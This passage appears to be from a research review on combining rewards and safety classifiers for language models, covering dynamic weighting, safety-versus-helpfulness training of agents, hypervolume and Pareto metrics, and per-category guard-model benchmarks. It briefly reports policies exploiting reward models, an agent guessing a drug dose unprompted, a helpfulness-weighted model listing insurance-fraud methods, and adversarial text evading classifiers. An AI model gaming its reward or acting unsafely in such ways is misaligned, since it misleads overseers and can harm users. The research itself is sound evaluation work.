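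The more ambitious version changes the proportions at each step. It multiplies objective i's weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η is a learning rate and μ controls how quickly the weights move, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Iᵢ is the inner product of the objective's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. Iᵢ is large if the objective still has a steep gradient, which suggests that the model has more to learn, or if improving that objective also improves the others.

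Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. With the GRPO algorithm, the method dominated all three sets of fixed weights. It matched the best of them on accuracy, at 83.6%, and its answers were clearer and averaged 650 tokens instead of 831 or more. It also dominated them with REINFORCE, but with RLOO one set of fixed weights was a percentage point more accurate. All these figures are averages over the efficient checkpoints of each run, so they don't prove that any particular model dominates another.

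The weight on brevity fell from a third to about a fifth, lower than in any of the fixed settings, yet the GRPO-trained model's answers were shorter. If the change in weights had only moved the model along the Pareto front, its answers would have been longer, so the fixed-weight runs had apparently not reached the best policies for their own weights. The efficiency guarantee for a weighted sum applies only to the policy that maximises it, and training may not find that policy.

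The method also did well on a coding task that rewards correct database queries and resistance to attack. It brought little improvement on Ministral-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate. In Lu and Jiang's later experiments, accuracy under dynamic weighting fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B. If a developer applied the method to types of harm, it would share ENCORE's weakness, because the size of a gradient reflects how much a model can still learn, not how bad the harm is.

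### Agents trained for safety and helpfulness

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) describes training that missed the best options. The experiments use ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an AI agent works with simulated tools and is scored separately for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much. One agent guessed a dose and entered it in the record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked for the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

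Plaut trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Some were trained for safety, some for helpfulness, some for one and then the other, and some on the average of the two scores. Two language models served as graders, and the one that hadn't scored a model's training data gave that model its final scores, so exploiting the training grader's quirks wouldn't have raised them.

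On average, 84% of the gains from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness. But across all the training setups, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, in a roughly linear relationship (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once did not improve this tradeoff, since its result fell on the same line.

The training data contained no such trade-off. They came from 27 models' attempts at the tasks, in which safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01), and GPT-5.1 did well on both. The best strategies were also simple, since an agent could get top marks by looking up the missing information before acting.

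The combined score isn't to blame, because it ranks the best strategy first. These are the typical scores that Plaut gives for different kinds of behaviour, with their averages:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers options | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 |
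| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tries something unsafe and fails | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–1.5 |

The choice of training pairs is a more likely cause. To get a clear signal, Plaut kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. The average score has a maximum of 3, so the worse response in a pair could score at most 1. A complete refusal averages 1.5 and a reckless success at least 1.5, so neither could typically appear as the worse response. The joint training taught the models to avoid attempts that were bad on both counts, but it included almost no pairs in which a response that did well on both was preferred to one that did well on only one. In the drug example, asking for the dose scores only half a point higher than guessing it, so that pair would have been left out.

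Keeping pairs with smaller gaps would test this explanation. Plaut notes that the joint training had far fewer usable pairs than the others, and leaves open whether the cause is DPO, too little data or a real conflict between the goals. The models are also small, and may be worse at careful investigation than GPT-5.1. Still, the study gives little evidence that averaging safety and helpfulness prevents a model from being good at both. A developer who sees this pattern should check which comparisons the model learned from before changing the aggregation rule.

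### Removing a reward model that the policy exploits

If a policy is exploiting one reward model in a combination, the developer can drop that model. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. Training starts with four reward models, which predict people's choices between images with 60% to 88% accuracy. At intervals, GPT-4o checks the generated images for early signs of exploitation. If it finds any, the system removes the reward model responsible, returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues training with the others. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images.

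Training dropped the two weaker reward models and kept the two stronger ones. Ba and colleagues also give each prompt its own targets, the efficient images among 50 samples, because some prompts allow higher scores than others. With these targets but all four reward models kept, 7.4% of the new images beat the original model's on all four rewards. Dropping the two weaker models raised this to 14.9%, even though the comparison still included their scores. Human annotators preferred the full method to a weighted sum of all four rewards 80% of the time.

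Removal works here because the four reward models overlap: they all roughly measure whether people will like an image. Harm classifiers may not overlap like this. If the policy learns to exploit the only classifier that measures fraud, dropping that classifier gives fraud a weight of zero, and the efficiency guarantee no longer holds. The developer would need to replace the classifier or retrain it on the replies it scored wrongly.

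## How are combinations measured, and what do the measures hide?

Two combinations can have nearly the same test score and make very different mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested content moderators on seven safety benchmarks with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Gemma 2 9B was right 82.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 84.7%. But Gemma missed 7.5% of the harmful items and flagged 27.2% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4.1 mini missed 24.9% of the harmful items and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones.

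Accuracy also depends on how common harm is in the test. If 1% of messages were harmful and the miss and false-flag rates stayed the same, Gemma's accuracy would fall to 73% and GPT-4.1 mini's would rise to 94%. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Gemma's precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, would fall from 77% to 3%. F1 also depends on how common harm is, because it combines precision P and recall R (the share of harmful messages caught) as 2PR/(P + R). Miss rates and false-flag rates don't change with the proportion of harmful messages, so they are safer to compare.

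The usual measure for reward models is accuracy on labelled pairs, which is how often the model scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so doubling all of a reward model's scores leaves its accuracy unchanged but doubles its influence when its scores are added to those of other models.

The evidence on whether pair accuracy predicts usefulness is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a high correlation between accuracy on its test and performance in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users, reports much weaker correlations. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking when used to pick the best of several responses, and at 0.37 with their ranking when used for reinforcement learning. The correlations for two other personalised benchmarks ranged from 0.03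 to 0.14.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests each criterion separately by training a simple classifier on the reward model's internal activations. This can show that the activations contain information about harmlessness, but not that the final score makes much use of it.

### Hypervolume and the reference point

Some methods offer a range of trade-offs, which researchers plot as a curve with one criterion on each axis. If one method's curve lies outside another's everywhere, the first method is better. Often the curves cross, or there are too many criteria to plot, so researchers reduce each set of results to a single number, its hypervolume. This is the area (or volume) of all the score combinations that lie between a chosen reference point and at least one of the results.

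Suppose combination A has two settings, which score (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) for protection against self-harm and fraud, and combination B has one setting, which scores (0.8, 0.8). With the origin as the reference point, each of A's results covers a rectangle of area 0.45, and the rectangles overlap by 0.25, so A's hypervolume is 0.65. B's is 0.64. With (0.4, 0.4) as the reference point, A's hypervolume is 0.09 and B's is 0.16, so B now ranks higher although the results are the same. With a reference point of (r, r), A's hypervolume minus B's is 0.01 − 0.2r, so A's is larger only if r is below 0.05.

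None of the three results dominates another. A developer who needs at least 0.85 for self-harm must choose A, whatever the hypervolumes are. But a developer who would otherwise toss a coin between A's settings would get an average of (0.7, 0.7), which B dominates.

Researchers have different rules for choosing the reference point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets it a tenth of the range beyond the worst score on each criterion among the efficient results. In this example that gives (0.46, 0.46), and B wins by 0.116 to 0.034. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) suggests setting it a full range beyond the worst score if extreme results matter. That gives (0.1, 0.1), and B wins by only 0.49 to 0.48.

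Hypervolume can also hide improvements on a criterion where all the results are already far from the reference point. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) shows this with an artificial example, and the same can happen with miss rates. Suppose the reference point is a 100% miss rate for both self-harm and fraud. Halving the self-harm miss rate from 2% to 1% raises the hypervolume by 1%, while cutting the fraud miss rate from 60% to 10% raises it by 125%.

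### PARM's 14.1% gain

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to steer a language model without retraining it. A reward model scores each possible next token, and the scores shift the language model's probabilities. An earlier method, GenARM, trains a separate reward model for each criterion and adds up their scores. PARM trains a single reward model that takes the trade-off weights as an input. Lin and colleagues tested both methods on Alpaca-7B with 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. PARM's hypervolume was 113.38, which is 14.1% higher than GenARM's 99.34.

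They define hypervolume but don't give their reference point, which affects the percentage gain. If both methods had the same best score on each criterion, moving the reference point further away would add the same area to both. Adding 100 units to each would cut the gain to 7%, while removing 50 units from each would raise it to 28%.

The second measure, the mean inner product, has a similar problem. It is the average weighted total over all the weightings. PARM's was 2.59 and GenARM's was 0.80, which the paper reports as a 223.8% increase. But reward scores usually have an arbitrary zero, so 5 could be added to every score without changing the responses, and the increase would shrink to 31%.

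Some of the hypervolume comes from settings that few companies would want. When Lin and colleagues put all the weight on helpfulness and asked the model how to commit insurance fraud, it listed several methods.

In this test, two existing reward models, one for each criterion, scored the responses. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes using such reward models to label the training pairs as well as to score the final responses. A method can then score higher by learning the reward models' mistakes, a form of over-optimisation that the test can't detect.

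Two later papers repeated the comparison, each adding a new method of its own. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, introduced CAGE, which treats the criteria as players competing to influence the language model. These are the hypervolumes, with multi-objective decoding as a third method for comparison:

| Tested by | Multi-objective decoding | GenARM | PARM | New method |
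|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 89.96 | 99.34 | 113.38 | (PARM) |
| Xie and colleagues | 88.73 | 97.68 | 108.95 | 129.16 (UniARM) |
| Chen and colleagues | 114.05 | 110.66 | 102.64 | 261.26 (CAGE) |

Xie and colleagues confirmed PARM's lead over GenARM, but Chen and colleagues found that GenARM did better. With a larger language model, Alpaca-65B, PARM led by 6.1% in the original paper but trailed by 15% in Chen and colleagues' test. The set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of test prompts and the maximum length of responses. The length limit alone can't explain the reversal, because Xie and colleagues used the same limit as Chen and colleagues. In all three papers, each paper's own new method came first.

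By Chen and colleagues' own figures, CAGE's hypervolume is 229% of the best older method's. That is an improvement of 129%, but they write that it is more than 200%.

### Efficiency alone rules out very little

Instead of using hypervolume, a developer could discard every dominated model, but this often leaves nearly all the models. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, used published results from two sets of trustworthiness tests for language models. One, TrustLLM, groups 31 detailed criteria under six headings such as safety and privacy. When Steinle applied Pareto efficiency at both levels, all 21 models were efficient. Averaging the detailed scores under each heading before comparing the models reduced the number to 11. In the other set, DecodingTrust, 7 of 8 models were efficient.

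A model can count as efficient because of a small lead on one criterion. In DecodingTrust, Llama 2 beats RedPajama on six of the eight criteria, including toxicity, where the scores are 80 and 18, and the two tie on fairness. RedPajama is still efficient because it leads by 3 points on the remaining criterion, robustness to misleading examples in the prompt, and no other model dominates it either.

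Dominance becomes rarer as the number of criteria grows. If scores were random and independent, one model would beat another on all 6 criteria one time in 64, and on all 31 criteria about one time in two billion. Splitting fraud into ten subtypes could therefore make a poor classifier efficient without any change to the classifier.

Adding a criterion can't make an efficient model inefficient, except by breaking a tie. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) compared programs that manage a language model's prompts and outputs. They report that a program built only for accuracy adds nothing to the combined hypervolume once safety and cost also count. But that program was also less accurate than their own (47.8% against 53.9%), so the extra criteria aren't the only reason it added nothing.

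Steinle's alternative, preference sampling, draws many random sets of weights. The model with the highest weighted total wins each draw, and a model's final score is the share of draws it wins. A team that disagrees about the weights can use this method to check whether its choice of model depends on their exact values, but the method relies on several assumptions.

Which model comes first can depend on how the weights are drawn. Steinle draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces weights that add up to 1 and has one adjustable parameter per criterion. With all the parameters at 1, GPT-4 came first on TrustLLM in 45% of draws. Raising the parameter for privacy to 2 lifted its average weight from 17% to 29%, and Llama 2 then came first most often, in 44% of draws.

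The method also assumes that a weighted sum captures what people want. Even with up to 100 million draws, only 5 of TrustLLM's 11 efficient models and 4 of DecodingTrust's 7 won. Steinle concludes that the others shouldn't count as trustworthy, and writes that the set of winners would approach the full efficient set with unlimited draws. The second claim isn't true in general, because an efficient compromise like the (0.45, 0.45) reply discussed earlier would not score highest under any weights, though a developer might still prefer it.

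Finally, the score counts only how often a model ranks first. Ernie had the second-highest average on TrustLLM but scored 0% when Steinle sampled preferences at both levels, while Open Assistant, 17th by average, scored 9.8%. A near-copy of the leading model would also lower the leader's score by ranking first in some of the samples, and Steinle suspects that GPT-3.5 lowered GPT-4's score this way on DecodingTrust.

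### Testing classifiers one category at a time

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open safety classifiers on 79,331 prompts in eight harm categories. These are some of the results, with the share of harmful prompts caught in all columns except the last:

| Classifier | All harms | Self-harm | Violence | Harassment | Threats | Harmless prompts flagged |
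|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84% | 98% | 98% | 78% | 73% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 93% | 96% | 76% | 61% | 31% |
| MD-Judge | 71% | 99% | 99% | 57% | 68% | 31% |
| EthicalEye | 60% | 42% | 19% | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 82% | 81% | 19% | 21% | 11% |
| MetaHateBERT | 16% | 5% | 4% | 29% | 9% | 10% |

The paper doesn't list false-flag rates, so the last column is calculated from its recall and precision. Its charts of each classifier's errors imply higher rates for every classifier except Qwen Guard. For Llama Guard, for example, they imply 27% instead of 11%.

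Harsh and colleagues rank the classifiers by recall because they consider missed harm worse than false flags. A classifier that flagged everything would come first by that measure. It would also outscore 8 of the 14 classifiers on F1, with a score of 0.71, because 55% of the prompts are harmful.

Eight of the 14 classifiers are Pareto efficient when compared on overall recall and calculated false-flag rates. When recall is split into the eight categories, all 14 are Pareto efficient, including MetaHateBERT, which misses 95% of the self-harm prompts.

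An overall average can hide a classifier's complete failure in one category. Only 173 of the prompts are about self-harm. If Qwen Guard missed them all, its overall recall would fall from 84.0% to 83.6% and it would still rank first. Weighting the eight categories equally makes such a failure more visible, but a classifier that caught 90% in seven categories and nothing in the eighth would average 78.75% and still rank above one that caught 78% in every category.

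Categories missing from a benchmark are harder to notice. Harsh and colleagues removed financial crime from their data because it fell outside their definition of safety, so their results don't show how well any of these classifiers catches fraud.

For about 85% of its prompts, the benchmark measures agreement with another classifier. These prompts, which include all the harmless ones, come from a dataset that Harsh and colleagues labelled using scores from Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. They called a prompt harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. Qwen Guard's 84% recall in the table depends on counting its "controversial" verdict as harmful. Counting it as safe would cut recall to 47% and move Qwen Guard from first place to tenth, but it would also cut the false-flag rate from 46% to about 7%.

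In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They had language models write examples that broke specific rules from published policies, then turn them into harmless examples on the same topics. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the harmful cybersecurity examples and 61% of the finance ones, but only 3% of the ones based on European data protection law. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 13% of the harmful examples from messaging platforms and none from finance, a domain that includes fraud and money laundering. Some of these failures reflect narrower policies rather than poor detection.

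A rising average can also hide a decline in one category. Kang and colleagues tested four versions of Llama Guard on 23 risk categories from Instagram's policies. Average F1 rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, but F1 for hate speech fell from 0.78 to 0.73 between the third and the fourth.

Five leading classifiers had all caught a set of harmful examples. After researchers added text designed to fool the classifiers, WildGuard missed 20% of the examples and the larger version of Granite Guardian missed 93%. Ordinary recall figures wouldn't show this difference.

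Category results can suggest which classifiers to combine. MD-Judge is strong on self-harm and EthicalEye on harassment, so flagging every prompt that either classifier flags would catch at least 99% of the self-harm prompts and 90% of the harassment prompts. But the combined false-flag rate could be from 36% to 67%, depending on how much the two classifiers' false flags overlap.

### What a sound report would contain

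A developer deciding whether to use a combination needs more than a headline score. A sound report would include:

- Results for each member alone and for the assembled system, on the same items. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the combination beats its best member. Testing only the members isn't enough, as the seven safeguards around Vicuna showed by refusing far more harmless prompts together than their separate results suggested. Publishing the verdict on every item, as Hu does, also lets others try different aggregation rules.
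- Every criterion separately, with the number of test items. MD-Judge's lead over Qwen Guard on self-harm comes down to three prompts. Even a classifier that caught all 173 could have a true miss rate of up to 1.7%, at 95% confidence.
- Several weightings, and the point at which the preferred option changes. If 1% of messages are harmful and Hu's error rates hold, Gemma is a better choice than GPT-4.1 mini only if a missed harmful message is more than about 120 times as bad as a false flag. Many developers will know which side of 120 they are on, even if they can't name an exact weight. A report that uses hypervolume should likewise state the reference point and try at least one other.
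- Human labels that nobody used to train the members, fit the weights or choose between versions. There should be enough in each category to check the rare harms, and the annotators should know which policy they are applying. Where they disagree, the report should give the split as well as the majority label, since a prompt that divides people three to two is weak evidence against a classifier that sided with the two.
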